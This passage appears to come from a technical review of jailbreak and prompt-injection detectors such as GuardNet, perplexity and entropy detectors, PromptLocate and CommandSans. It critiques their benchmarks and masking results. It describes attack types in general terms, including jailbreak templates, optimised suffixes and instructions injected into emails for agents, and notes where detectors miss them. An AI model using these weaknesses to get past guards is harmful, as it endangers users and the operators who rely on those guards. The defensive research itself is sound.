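With GuardNet's real setting, k = 32, it would contain all 20. In any prompt of up to 32 tokens, the attention rule links every token to every other, provided the window is wide enough. Links from word order and grammar then add nothing, because the formula merges all links without recording their source. The graph of a 40-token prompt is nearly as dense, since each token has attention links to at least 31 of the other 39. The graph can represent grammar distinctly only in longer prompts, but two of the three datasets in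 the 2025 experiments consist of short sentences with an attack added.

### From the graph to a verdict

GuardNet processes the graph with two graph-attention layers. Such a layer gives each token a new vector, a weighted average over the tokens it has links to, and learns the weights during training. In the standard version, the layer computes

e_ij = LeakyReLU(a · [Uh_i || Uh_j]),

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_n exp(e_in),

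h_i′ = σ(Σ_j α_ij Uh_j).

Here h_i is the current vector of token i, and the matrix U and the vector a hold learned weights. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, and σ is another non-linear function. The sums run over the tokens that token i links to.

In the example, "works" has links to "plot", "never" and "quite". If their scores e are 2, 1 and 0, their weights α are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new vector of "works" depends mostly on "plot". (Implementations usually include the token itself in the average.) GuardNet's first layer does this four times in parallel with different learned weights, and the second does it once. After two layers, a token's vector includes information from tokens two links away. The Longformer vectors already contain information from the surrounding text, so one word can affect another even without the graph layers.

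GuardNet then averages the token vectors and classifies the result as an ordinary encoder classifier would:

g = (h₁⁽²⁾ + … + h_L⁽²⁾) / L, z = Wg + b, and p₁ = softmax(z)₁,

where L is the number of tokens and the superscript marks the output of the second layer. It flags the prompt if p₁ exceeds a threshold τ, and a separate network then chooses tokens to mask. Forough and colleagues trained the prompt-level network with cross-entropy loss for ten passes through the data, in batches of eight prompts.

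The averaging step may make short attacks in long prompts harder to detect. Twelve adversarial tokens make up 30% of the average in a 40-token prompt but 1.2% in a 1,000-token one. The loss of signal could be smaller than this, because the adversarial tokens also change the vectors of surrounding tokens through the encoder and the graph layers. The published experiments did not vary the length of the text around an attack, so they do not show whether longer prompts make attacks harder to detect.

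### The 2025 results

Forough and colleagues made each adversarial prompt by applying an attack to a benign one. Two of the datasets use PLeak, one on sentences from financial news and the other on 10,662 snippets from film reviews. The third uses LLM-Fuzzer, with its 77 templates and 100 questions. The researchers built all the attacks against Llama 2 7B and used the model only for this.

They split each dataset into five folds. In each of five runs, they trained GuardNet on four folds and tested it on the fifth, holding out some of the training data to choose the threshold and decide when to stop training. The table gives the averages over the five runs, in percent.

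| Dataset | GuardNet precision | GuardNet recall | GuardNet F1 | TextDefense F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak, financial news | 90.3 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 72.1 |
| PLeak, film reviews | 97.9 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 79.1 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 66.4 |

Forough and colleagues give lower F1 scores for TextDefense on the two PLeak datasets in their text (67.2 and 67.4) than in their table. The table's scores are probably correct, because they follow from the precision and recall printed beside them. GuardNet leads by a wide margin with either set of scores.

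TextDefense is a weak baseline, however. Its developers designed it to detect text altered to fool a classifier, and it does not learn from examples of jailbreaks. It measures each word's importance by deleting the word and checking how much an encoder's output changes. It then computes how evenly importance is distributed over the prompt, using a measure that Forough and colleagues describe as based on entropy. In a four-word prompt, the entropy is 1.36 bits if one word has 70% of the importance and the others have 10% each, and 2 bits if each word has 25%. TextDefense flags prompts where the distribution is unusually even, on the hypothesis that a few words dominate in benign text.

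That hypothesis seems to fail for LLM-Fuzzer prompts. On a balanced test set, flagging every prompt gives 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%. TextDefense flagged nearly every prompt, with 50.1% precision, 98.3% recall and an F1 of 66.4%. GuardNet's 33-point lead on this dataset is therefore over a detector that did no better than flagging everything.

GuardNet's errors on the PLeak datasets were all false positives. With equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, a precision of 90.3% at full recall means it wrongly flagged about 11% of the news sentences, compared with about 2% of the film reviews. The benign prompts were statements from articles and reviews, whereas real users mostly send questions and instructions, so a classifier could have scored well on the PLeak data by flagging any prompt that contained an instruction.

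Forough and colleagues do not specify the benign prompts for LLM-Fuzzer. If these were the bare questions from the attack set, a guard could separate the classes almost perfectly by length alone, since the attack templates are much longer. It would also learn to pass questions that were chosen because a model should refuse them. An F1 of 99.8 would be much more impressive if the benign prompts were long role-play texts with harmless questions.

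### Templates that appear in both training and test data

Random folds cause a problem when an attack generates many prompts from a few templates. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used 7,700 GPT-Fuzzer prompts, a number that suggests each of 77 templates was paired with each of 100 questions. Splitting these prompts at random into five folds would put about 80 prompts from each template in the training data and 20 in the test data. A classifier could then recognise nearly every attack in the test set by its template, without learning anything that would help it detect attacks that use new templates.

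GuardNet's LLM-Fuzzer prompts may have varied more, since the attack also mutates its templates. But mutated versions of a template still share much of their wording, and Forough and colleagues don't mention keeping them in the same fold. The PLeak data may have the same problem. Forough and colleagues say PLeak uses a small pool of adversarial queries, and if they added each query to many sentences, the classifier saw most of the test queries during training.

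Akhi's experiments show how large this effect can be. The dataset contains 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories, built from shared templates. When Akhi tested DeBERTa on a random tenth of the training pool, it classified every prompt correctly with all three random seeds. Of the held-out prompts, 70.1% shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

Akhi then trained the same model without any examples of three attack types: encoded text, instructions split into parts, and attacks in languages other than English. The test set also used new documents and new attack wordings. Accuracy fell to 75.5% and F1 to 77.9%. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 79.5%, because two-thirds of the test prompts were attacks. The classifier had far fewer false alarms than flagging every prompt would have produced, but it missed most of the encoded attacks.

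The missing attack types may not be the only cause of the drop, because the documents and wordings were also new. But when Akhi added 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data, accuracy on a subset of the test prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model made a comparable difference. The classifier could evidently learn to detect these attacks from a few examples of them, but not from examples of other attacks.

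*Spectral Guardrails*, a 2026 paper that proposes a detector based on the target's internals, makes the broader claim that text-based detectors succeed because of lexical quirks in current benchmarks, which disappear when an attack is paraphrased. Prompt Guard 2 did well on a benchmark with new sources, so the claim is too strong for all text-based detectors, but it is reasonable to suspect that any score from random folds depends on such quirks.

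A researcher can reduce the problem by putting all prompts that share a template in the same fold, so that no template used in training appears in the test. Majhi and colleagues verified that no identical text appeared in both their training and test data, but this check misses prompts that use the same template with different questions.

Scores from random folds still have some use, because many attackers copy published templates or run published tools, and a guard that detects new prompts from a known tool will stop some of them. GuardNet's 2025 results are good evidence that it can detect new prompts from PLeak and LLM-Fuzzer as Forough and colleagues implemented them, though their version of PLeak may differ from the original.

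### New sentences with the same attack

To measure what they call cross-domain generalisation, Forough and colleagues also trained GuardNet on one PLeak dataset and tested it on the other, without changing the threshold. GuardNet's F1 was 95.5 when trained on financial news and tested on film reviews, and 99.0 in the other direction. TextDefense scored 70.0 in both directions.

The test changes the sentences around the attack but keeps the attack method, the target's task and its system prompt. It therefore rules out the possibility that GuardNet learned what news sentences or film reviews look like and flagged anything different, because that shortcut would have failed on the other dataset. The test provides no evidence about attacks other than PLeak.

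The scores vary more with the training data than with the test data. Assuming balanced classes again, the guards trained on financial news wrongly flagged about 11% of news sentences and 9% of film reviews, while those trained on film reviews wrongly flagged about 2% of both. So news sentences were not harder to classify, and the training runs on financial news more likely produced thresholds that were too low. GuardNet's AUC on financial news was 99.8%, so a higher threshold would probably have removed most of the false alarms.

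### The 2026 results

In 2026, Forough and colleagues published new results on six benchmarks, this time with other trained classifiers for comparison. These included fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, and a convolutional network (CNN), an older and simpler design that looks for short patterns of words. They also included Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content. JailbreakBench is a public benchmark of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The table gives prompt-level F1 in percent. A dash means the results page lists no score.

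| Guard | LLM-Fuzzer | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| GuardNet | 90.0 | 98.5 |
| RoBERTa | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| CNN | 78.6 | – |
| BERT | 78.0 | 89.4 |
| Llama Guard | – | 77.0 |
| TextDefense | 66.3 | 69.7 |

GuardNet's score on LLM-Fuzzer is almost ten points lower than in 2025. On balanced data, an F1 of 99.8 means about two errors per thousand prompts, and an F1 of 90.0 means about a hundred. Forough and colleagues don't explain the drop. They may have generated new attacks, chosen harder benign prompts, kept related templates in the same fold, or changed GuardNet itself.

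TextDefense's score hardly changed, from 66.4 to 66.3, but this is very weak evidence that the test data stayed the same, because a detector that flags nearly every prompt will score about 66.7 on any balanced dataset. The other classifiers' scores suggest that the 2026 test was probably not trivial. If attacks and benign prompts had differed mainly in length or in a few stock phrases, even the CNN should have scored well above 78.6. We cannot tell whether the earlier test was easier without scores for the CNN or RoBERTa on the 2025 data.

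The lower score is more useful to a defender because it comes with comparisons against other guards a developer might use. GuardNet performed best on both benchmarks.

GuardNet's 21-point lead over Llama Guard does not show that GuardNet has the better design. Forough and colleagues mark RoBERTa as fine-tuned but not Llama Guard, which suggests that they used Llama Guard as Meta released it. In that case, Llama Guard, unlike GuardNet, had not learned from examples in the benchmark. Llama Guard is also designed to detect harmful content rather than attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

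### Training data and architecture

The 2026 comparison suggests that supervised training accounts for more than half of GuardNet's lead over TextDefense on both benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, RoBERTa, an ordinary encoder trained on labelled attacks, scores 23.6 points higher than TextDefense, and GuardNet scores 5.2 points higher than RoBERTa. RoBERTa therefore achieves about four-fifths of the total gain. On LLM-Fuzzer, the gaps are 12.9 and 10.8 points, so RoBERTa achieves a little over half.

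The remaining 5.2 and 10.8 points may not come from the graph, because GuardNet and RoBERTa also differ in their encoders and training. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, while GuardNet's Longformer encoder accepts 4,096. This could matter for LLM-Fuzzer prompts, since many are long. If Forough and colleagues truncated long prompts for RoBERTa, they may have cut off the end of some attacks. GuardNet also keeps its encoder frozen, while fine-tuning normally changes the whole network. A frozen encoder may overfit less on a small dataset.

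Repeating the experiment with one component removed (an ablation) would help to separate these effects. Forough and colleagues credit GuardNet's effectiveness to the hybrid graph, the attention heads, the two-stage design and the token-level loss, but neither set of results includes a run with any of these removed. The claim that the graph causes the improvement is therefore still a hypothesis.

Other studies suggest that architecture matters less than training data, at least when the test set resembles the training set. Majhi and colleagues combined nine public collections into 43,523 prompts, split them at random and compared several kinds of classifier. One was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. It had no pretrained encoder and used only word and character frequencies and simple features such as length and the share of punctuation. Majhi and colleagues also fine-tuned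 Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, for the task. LightGBM's F1 was within one point of Gemma-2B's, and LightGBM cost about a fifth as much to run.

This result suggests either that jailbreaks are easy to recognise from their vocabulary or that the random split made the test easy. The second explanation has some support, because when Majhi and colleagues trained on four of the collections and tested on the other five, F1 fell below 0.43 for every classifier based on word frequencies. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of about 0.98, since 97% of the test prompts were attacks. But the drop may also reflect a change in the task, as the five test collections, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, consist largely of harmful requests in plain words, whereas much of the training data wraps requests in jailbreak templates.

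Akhi's comparison does the reverse and holds the architecture constant. It includes three public guards, two from ProtectAI and one from deepset, that use the same version of DeBERTa as Akhi's classifier. On the test set with three attack types withheld from Akhi's training data, the four guards' accuracy ranged from 73.0% to 93.6%. The best was ProtectAI's second version, which caught all 300 encoded attacks, while Akhi's classifier caught 18.2% of them. On two types of injection that were in its training data, Akhi's classifier caught every attack and ProtectAI's caught about 80%. Each guard was strongest on the attacks that its training data covered, or in ProtectAI's case probably covered.

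Guards with the same architecture differ by up to about 20 points, which is more than GuardNet's lead over RoBERTa on either benchmark. The comparison is rough because the datasets are different. Still, a developer with limited time would probably gain more from collecting examples of new attacks than from replacing an ordinary encoder with a graph.

Forough and colleagues could test the graph directly, with little compute, by averaging the frozen Longformer vectors and training the same linear classifier on the averages, without the graph layers. If F1 on LLM-Fuzzer stayed near 90, the gain over RoBERTa would come from the encoder or from freezing it. If F1 fell towards 79, the gain would come from the graph layers. A further run with every token linked to every other would then show whether word order and grammar matter or whether any extra attention layers would work as well.

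## Experiments on locating the adversarial tokens

When a guard classifies only the whole prompt, the developer can either block the prompt or forward it. With a token-level mask, the developer can also remove the attack and forward the rest. This works only if the guard finds the right tokens and the remaining text is safe and useful. Most experiments on token-level detection measure only how well the guard finds the tokens.

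### GuardNet's token stage

GuardNet runs its token stage only on prompts that the prompt-level stage has flagged, so the token stage cannot catch attacks that the prompt-level stage missed. For the token stage, Forough and colleagues train a separate network on the graph and Longformer vectors from the prompt-level stage.

1. Three graph-attention layers, with eight, four and one attention heads, update the vector of each token.
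2. A linear layer turns each token's final vector into two logits, and softmax turns these into p_i, the probability that token i is adversarial.
3. The guard marks token i if p_i exceeds a threshold τ_T.
4. It replaces each marked token with a neutral placeholder (the word "mask" in brackets) and forwards the edited prompt.

This network has no averaging step, so a long prompt does not dilute a short attack in the same way. On one graphics card, the stage took 38 to 52 milliseconds per prompt on the PLeak datasets and 727 milliseconds on LLM-Fuzzer, whose prompts are longer.

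Most tokens in a typical prompt are benign, and a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy could do well by marking very few. Forough and colleagues therefore use focal loss:

L = −(α/N) Σ (1 − p_i)^γ ln p_i − ((1 − α)/N) Σ p_i^γ ln(1 − p_i).

The first sum runs over the adversarial tokens and the second over the benign ones. N is the number of tokens, α sets the relative weight of the two classes, and γ reduces the loss from tokens the network classifies well. With γ = 2, an adversarial token with p = 0.9 contributes 0.001 before weighting, and one with p = 0.1 contributes 1.87, about 1,800 times as much. Under cross-entropy, the ratio would be 22.

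Forough and colleagues give α = 0.95 in their text, which makes an adversarial token count 19 times as much as a benign one, but their list of settings gives weights of 1 and 50. Either choice pushes the network towards marking too many tokens as adversarial. If a token has an estimated 5% chance of being adversarial, the expected loss with a weight ratio of 19 is lowest at p = 0.5. With a ratio of 50, a 2% chance is enough. A high threshold can offset this, and they choose τ_T on validation data.

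### Which tokens count as adversarial

Forough and colleagues create the training labels by applying an attack to a benign prompt and aligning the two versions. Tokens that stayed the same are labeled 0, and tokens that differ are labeled 1. If the attack adds seven words to a five-word sentence, the labels are five zeros and seven ones. The method needs no human annotators, but it does need the original prompt, so researchers can use it only on attacks they generated themselves.

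Labels of this kind mark what the attack added, which may not be what makes the prompt harmful. For prompt leaking, these are usually the same, because the added query is the whole attack and the rest is a harmless sentence. Jailbreak templates are different. Suppose the policy forbids advice on picking locks, and a user puts a question about it inside a story about a master thief. The labels would mark only the story, because that is what was added to the question, so a mask that matched them perfectly would remove the story and forward the forbidden question.

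As with the deletions in erase-and-check, the defence then depends on the target having been trained to refuse. This is often reasonable, since people write jailbreak templates for questions that models refuse when asked directly, but the defence may fail if the target has had little safety training.

GuardNet's LLM-Fuzzer data follow this pattern if the original prompts were the bare questions, which Forough and colleagues do not specify.

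Attacks that rewrite the whole prompt are another difficulty, because nearly every token differs from the original and so counts as adversarial. The exceptions are words such as "the" that happen to occur in both versions. A network trained on such labels would learn to mark everything except a few common words.

### GuardNet's token-level scores

Forough and colleagues compare GuardNet with Dynamic Attention, which measures how far each token's attention pattern differs from those in benign text and uses a small classifier to label the unusual tokens. The 2025 results are percentages averaged over five folds.

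| Dataset | Guard | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak, financial news | GuardNet | 95.4 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 |
| | Dynamic Attention | 94.0 | 90.8 | 64.2 | 75.2 |
| PLeak, film reviews | GuardNet | 95.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| | Dynamic Attention | 93.1 | 97.2 | 59.5 | 73.8 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | GuardNet | 73.2 | 63.5 | 90.8 | 74.7 |
| | Dynamic Attention | 68.6 | 37.6 | 66.4 | 48.0 |

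The reported IoU values (81.8, 83.8 and 59.6 for GuardNet) add no information beyond the F1 scores, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1).

On the PLeak datasets, part of GuardNet's lead over Dynamic Attention probably comes from the choice of threshold. On film reviews, the two guards have almost the same token-level AUC, 98.8% and 98.3%, so they rank tokens about equally well. Dynamic Attention's very high precision and low recall suggest that its threshold was too strict. On LLM-Fuzzer, however, GuardNet ranks tokens better, with an AUC of 83.0% against 68.0%.

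GuardNet's masks transferred well between the two PLeak datasets. Its IoU was 84.6% when Forough and colleagues trained it on financial news and tested it on film reviews, and 82.2% in the other direction. Dynamic Attention's IoU was 51.4% and 44.0%, respectively. GuardNet's figures are slightly higher than when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. As with the prompt-level test, this is evidence only about PLeak queries in new sentences.

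### How much benign text the mask removes

The table does not include the false positive rate, but accuracy, precision and recall together determine it. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, the share of tokens that are adversarial is

π = (1 − A) / (R/P + 1 − 2R),

and the share of benign tokens that the guard marks is πR(1/P − 1) / (1 − π). The table below gives the result per 1,000 tokens for GuardNet.

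| Dataset | Adversarial tokens | Of these, marked | Benign tokens | Of these, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak, financial news | 228 | 208 | 772 | 26 (3%) |
| PLeak, film reviews | 277 | 255 | 723 | 27 (4%) |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 437 | 396 | 563 | 228 (40%) |

The results are approximate because the calculation treats the published figures, which are averages over folds, as if they came from one pool of tokens. But the difference between 3% and 40% is far too large to be an effect of averaging.

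At a false positive rate of 3%, removing the marked tokens deletes about one benign token from a 30-token news sentence. At 40%, it deletes six from a 15-token question, and the user may get an answer to a different question or no answer at all. GuardNet marks about 62% of all tokens in the LLM-Fuzzer data. Its F1 of 74.7 there is only about 14 points higher than the score from marking every token, which is about 61.

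By the same arithmetic, Dynamic Attention's row implies that 22% of the LLM-Fuzzer tokens are adversarial, half the 44% implied by GuardNet's row. The PLeak datasets show similar gaps. The shares should match if both guards were tested on the same tokens. One explanation that roughly fits is that Forough and colleagues scored GuardNet's token stage only on attack prompts, but scored Dynamic Attention on benign prompts as well. Dynamic Attention would then have had more opportunities for false alarms, and its low precision on LLM-Fuzzer would not be comparable with GuardNet's.

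An adversarial share of 44% is also too low for long templates wrapped around bare questions. If a 300-token template surrounded a 15-token question and only the question counted as benign, 95% of the tokens would be adversarial. The original prompts must have been longer than bare questions, or the alignment must have matched much of the templates' wording.

Forough and colleagues did not send the masked prompts to a target model in their 2025 experiments, so it is unknown whether the 9% of adversarial tokens that GuardNet misses are enough for an attack to succeed, or whether the remaining text is still useful to the user. Masking 40% of the benign tokens might stop many jailbreaks simply by garbling the question.

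### Token-level results from 2026

In their newer results, Forough and colleagues report token-level F1 for JailbreakBench and for Raccoon, a benchmark of prompt-leaking attacks. They also add to the comparison a GRU, an older kind of network that reads tokens in order.

| Guard | JailbreakBench | Raccoon |
|---|---|---|
| GuardNet | 97.98 | 86.87 |
| RoBERTa | 91.70 | 68.86 |
| BERT | 90.49 | 68.86 |
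| GRU | 83.31 | 68.25 |
| Dynamic Attention | 65.08 | 39.56 |

On JailbreakBench, RoBERTa accounts for about four-fifths of the gain over Dynamic Attention, similar to its share of the gain over TextDefense at the prompt level. Labelled training data again seem to matter more than the graph.

On Raccoon, RoBERTa and BERT have the same score to two decimal places, which is unlikely for two different networks that have both learned something. The match may be a copying error, or both networks may have marked every token as adversarial, which would give exactly this score if 53% of the tokens were adversarial. The GRU's score is so close that it may have marked nearly every token too. In that case, GuardNet's 18-point lead would be over networks that had failed to learn the task, and training them with better settings might close much of the gap.

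The results page has no token-level score for LLM-Fuzzer, the attack on which GuardNet's masks performed worst in 2025. It also has no test of masked prompts on a target model.

### Marking improbable text

GuardNet needs labelled attacks. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, use none to train their detector. They compare two explanations for each token: either it comes from ordinary language, or an attacker's program picked it at random. A language model supplies the probability of each token under the first explanation. For the second, they give every printable token the same probability. They then choose the mask c (a list of zeros and ones) with the lowest total cost:

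cost(c) = Σ cost of token i + λ Σ |c_{i+1} − c_i| + μ Σ c_i.

The penalty for an unmarked token is −ln of its probability under the language model, often called its surprise. The penalty for a marked token is −ln of its probability under the random explanation. The λ term adds a penalty for every switch between marked and unmarked text, which favours unbroken spans, and μ raises or lowers the penalty for marking any token.

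In the following invented example, a marked token costs 10, λ is 3 and μ is 0.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| Marked if λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Marked if λ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the switching penalty, the method marks every token with a surprise above 10. With the penalty, it treats token 3 as an ordinary rare word, because marking it would reduce the total by 1 but add 6 in switching penalties. It includes token 7 in the span because leaving it out would require two more switches. A standard algorithm finds the best mask in one forward and one backward pass, without trying all 256 masks.

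Hu and colleagues also offer a probabilistic version. It gives every possible mask a weight of exp(−cost), and the probability that token i is adversarial is the share of the total weight that belongs to masks that mark it. These probabilities can colour the text as a heatmap, and the method also gives a probability that the prompt contains no attack. That probability was 0.99997 for a request to plan a theft from a charity, and fell to about 10⁻²⁷ with an optimised suffix added. The method therefore treats the harmful request itself as normal text, and a mask based on it would leave that request for the target model to refuse.

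This method works with a surrogate model, and by default Hu and colleagues use the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and runs on an ordinary processor in less than a gigabyte of memory. They tested 107 harmful requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without, and separated the two groups perfectly. Token-level F1 was 93.5 for the optimisation version and 94.0 for the probabilistic one. After they tuned λ and μ for each language model, F1 was 97.6 with GPT-2 and 99.9 with Llama 2 13B. They compared 861 combinations of settings and describe no separate data for tuning, so these scores are probably somewhat too high.

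All the attacks were gibberish and all the benign text was short requests in plain English, but normal prompts can contain much stranger text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false positives. The switching penalty does not prevent these, because a block of code, like the gibberish, is an unbroken span.

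The λ penalty also makes short attacks harder to find. With the default λ of 20, the method marks a suffix only if its tokens together exceed the penalty for marking them by 20, or by 40 for a block in the middle of a prompt. Fluent attacks would rarely reach either figure.

### Detecting a change in uncertainty

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) look for suffixes that read more like normal text. They use entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy is low after "The capital of France is" and high after "My favourite word is". A suffix can consist of fairly probable tokens and still keep the model unusually uncertain about what comes next.

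1. The model reads the system prompt, and the detector records the entropy at each token. The median μ₀ serves as the normal level, and a scaled median distance from it, σ₀, as the normal spread.
2. As the model reads the user's text, the detector converts each entropy H_t into Z_t = (H_t − μ₀) / σ₀.
3. It keeps a running total, W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t), which falls back to zero when entropy is normal and grows when entropy stays high.
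4. It raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold h, and estimates that the suffix began just after the last zero.

This procedure is a form of CUSUM, a classic method for detecting a lasting change in a series of measurements. For example, if the values of Z are −0.5, 0.4, −0.6, 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.9 and h is 4, then the values of W are 0, 0.4, 0, 1.2, 2.0, 3.5, 4.4. The alarm comes at token 7, and the estimated start is token 4.

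The probabilities come from the deployed model itself, which already computes them when it reads the prompt. The detector therefore adds almost no computation for a company that runs its own model, but it is not a prompt-only guard, and developers who use a closed API may be unable to run it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test whether a surrogate model could supply the probabilities instead. Their results are somewhat encouraging, because the method worked to some extent on all six models they used to score the same user messages, with F1 between 0.77 and 0.85. An attack optimised against one model evidently has a detectable effect on the entropies of others. A surrogate would also need some text for its baseline, and a guard that cannot read the system prompt would have to use a different text.

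The benchmark contains 1,012 attacks from five suffix-generating methods and 1,012 benign prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. Perplexity over the whole message performed at about chance level, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51. Windowed perplexity, which averages surprisal over short blocks of tokens and uses the highest average, did better. On Llama 2 7B, its best F1 was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the entropy method.

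The running total may matter more than the entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept a running total of surprise instead of entropy, F1 rose to 0.87, while checking single tokens gave 0.73 for surprise and 0.70 for entropy. Hu and colleagues' switching penalty relies on the same idea, that several odd tokens in a row are better evidence than one. Any language model can supply surprise values, so a running total of surprise might suit a prompt-only guard.

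The localisation result also favours the entropy method. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged had alarms only inside the suffix, against 17.0% to 46.3% for windowed perplexity, depending on the block length. These percentages include flagged benign prompts, which have no suffix. The entropy method raised no alarms before a suffix, so the 79.6% is its prompt-level precision, and the other 20.4% are false alarms on benign prompts. When only attacks are counted, the entropy method placed every alarm inside the suffix, while windowed perplexity did so for 31% to 76% of the attacks it flagged.

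A method can score perfectly on this measure without producing a good mask. An alarm on the fortieth token of a suffix counts as correct, and a running total tends to raise its alarm late, so it is unlikely to raise one before the suffix begins. A developer who wants to delete the suffix needs to know where it begins. The procedure estimates this, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not report the estimate's error. The procedure also does not estimate where the attack ends, which is acceptable only if the attack runs to the end of the prompt.

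### Local signals that a summary can lose

A token-level guard might also detect attacks that a whole-prompt classifier misses. Most whole-prompt classifiers reduce the prompt to one vector before classifying it, and this step may lose a local signal. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested this in a related detector, a probe that reads a model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

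Doda used probes trained on plainly worded harmful requests and benign prompts, then put new harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe detected 95.0% of the requests in plain form but 72.2% inside templates, where it missed 250 of 900. Doda found the original request word for word in 87 of the missed prompts. In those prompts, the probe's highest score within the request averaged 0.998, but its score at the final token averaged 0.174.

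A high score at some token is not in itself a sign of harm, so this is not clear evidence that the probe detected the request and then stopped detecting it. When Doda classified prompts by their highest token score, it flagged every jailbreak but also every benign prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The highest scores on those questions also averaged 0.998 for Llama.

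A further experiment is more convincing. Doda fitted two simple statistical models of how hidden states change from token to token, one on harmful prompts and one on benign prompts, and classified each new prompt by which model assigned its hidden states the higher probability. This caught 236 of the 250 missed jailbreaks and cut false positives on XSTest from 23.0% to 9.5%. Results on two other language models were similar. The earlier hidden states did contain information that the probe could not get from the last one.

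Doda's detectors use the target's internals, so the evidence applies to prompt-only guards only by analogy. GuardNet's prompt-level stage and ordinary encoder classifiers also classify a prompt from a single vector, but unlike Doda's probe, they are trained on wrapped requests, so they may learn to keep the signal. The failure of the highest score also suggests that developers should not block a prompt just because one token in its mask is marked.

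### What happens after removal

Two studies of prompt injection measured how often attacks succeed after the guard removes the marked text and how useful the remaining text is. Both concern attacks hidden in material that an application reads for an honest user, such as reviews, emails or web pages.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, locate the injected text in three steps.

1. They split the material into segments, with a boundary wherever two neighbouring words have sufficiently different embeddings.
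2. They search for the first segment that makes the text up to that point look contaminated. The detector for this is a fine-tuned language model with an instruction to repeat a secret key. If the material contains a competing instruction, the model tends to follow that one and omit the key.
3. They look for injected data after the injected instruction, such as a sentence that the attacker wants the target to classify. GPT-2 estimates whether the suspect text makes the text that follows it less probable.

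The search in step 2 repeatedly halves the range. If the attack starts in the fifth of eight segments, the detector needs three checks: the first four segments (clean), the first six (contaminated) and the first five (contaminated). It then removes the fifth segment and repeats the search until the rest looks clean. Testing segments one at a time would be much less reliable, because the standard detector missed 81% of contaminated segments in one experiment, and a version trained on segments missed 63%.

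PromptLocate needs no access to the target, but it reads the application's own instruction. It took about 11 seconds per sample on a modest graphics card, so it suits only material that a faster detector has already flagged.

Across seven attacks, the target's average score on the attacker's task fell from between 0.28 and 0.50 before removal to between 0.06 and 0.08 afterwards. Some of the remaining score is coincidental, because when the user and the attacker both want a sentiment label, a mistake on the user's task can match the attacker's choice. Removing exactly the right text still leaves a score of 0.06. Jia and colleagues also designed eight attacks to defeat the three steps. Scores after removal were at most 0.09, but these tests assumed that a detector had already flagged the material.

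They also tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses simulated services such as a bank account or a messaging system. The target was GPT-4o.

| Setting | Attack success before removal | Attack success after | Tasks completed, clean data | Under attack | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 65% | 0% | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| Travel | 54% | 6% | 65% | 37% | 63% |
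| Slack | 92% | 5% | 90% | 62% | 71% |
| Workspace | 23% | 6% | 68% | 30% | 63% |

In the Slack row, the mask found only 73% of the injected words, yet attack success fell from 92% to 5% because the mask removed the words the attack depended on. The agent still completed far fewer tasks than on clean data. Token-level scores are a poor substitute for this kind of test because recall alone would not have predicted either result.

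### Removing instructions instead of attacks

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, redefined the labels to mark every instruction addressed to an AI system, whether or not it is malicious. If an email asks John to make a payment and also orders his email assistant to forward bank statements, the classifier should remove only the order to the assistant. Das and colleagues trained the classifier, a small multilingual encoder, on 4,000 harmless samples labelled by GPT-4. For a second version, CommandSans*, they added 5,431 synthetic tool outputs with malicious instructions inserted.

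They compared both with a detector that blocks the agent when it finds an attack, and with a similar classifier trained to mark only malicious text. The results are percentages for GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 46.9 | 34.7 |
| Blocking detector | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Removal of malicious text | 79.4 | 54.0 | 21.9 |
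| CommandSans | 74.2 | 63.0 | 5.8 |
| CommandSans* | 77.3 | 63.8 | 3.5 |

The blocking detector stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 7 of 97 tasks when there was no attack at all. That loss comes from false positives, and a better detector would avoid most of it. Under attack, however, even a perfect blocking detector would stop the agent whenever it met an injection, so removal has an advantage there that better detection cannot eliminate. (The defences that appear to improve performance without an attack may owe this to chance, since the benchmark has so few tasks.)

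The comparison between the two ways of labelling is the most useful one for building a mask. Removing malicious text left attack success at 21.9%, while removing all instructions to an AI cut it to 5.8% or less. The training data also differed, so the labelling may not explain the whole gap. Still, it is easier to tell from the text whether a sentence addresses an AI than whether its writer meant harm.

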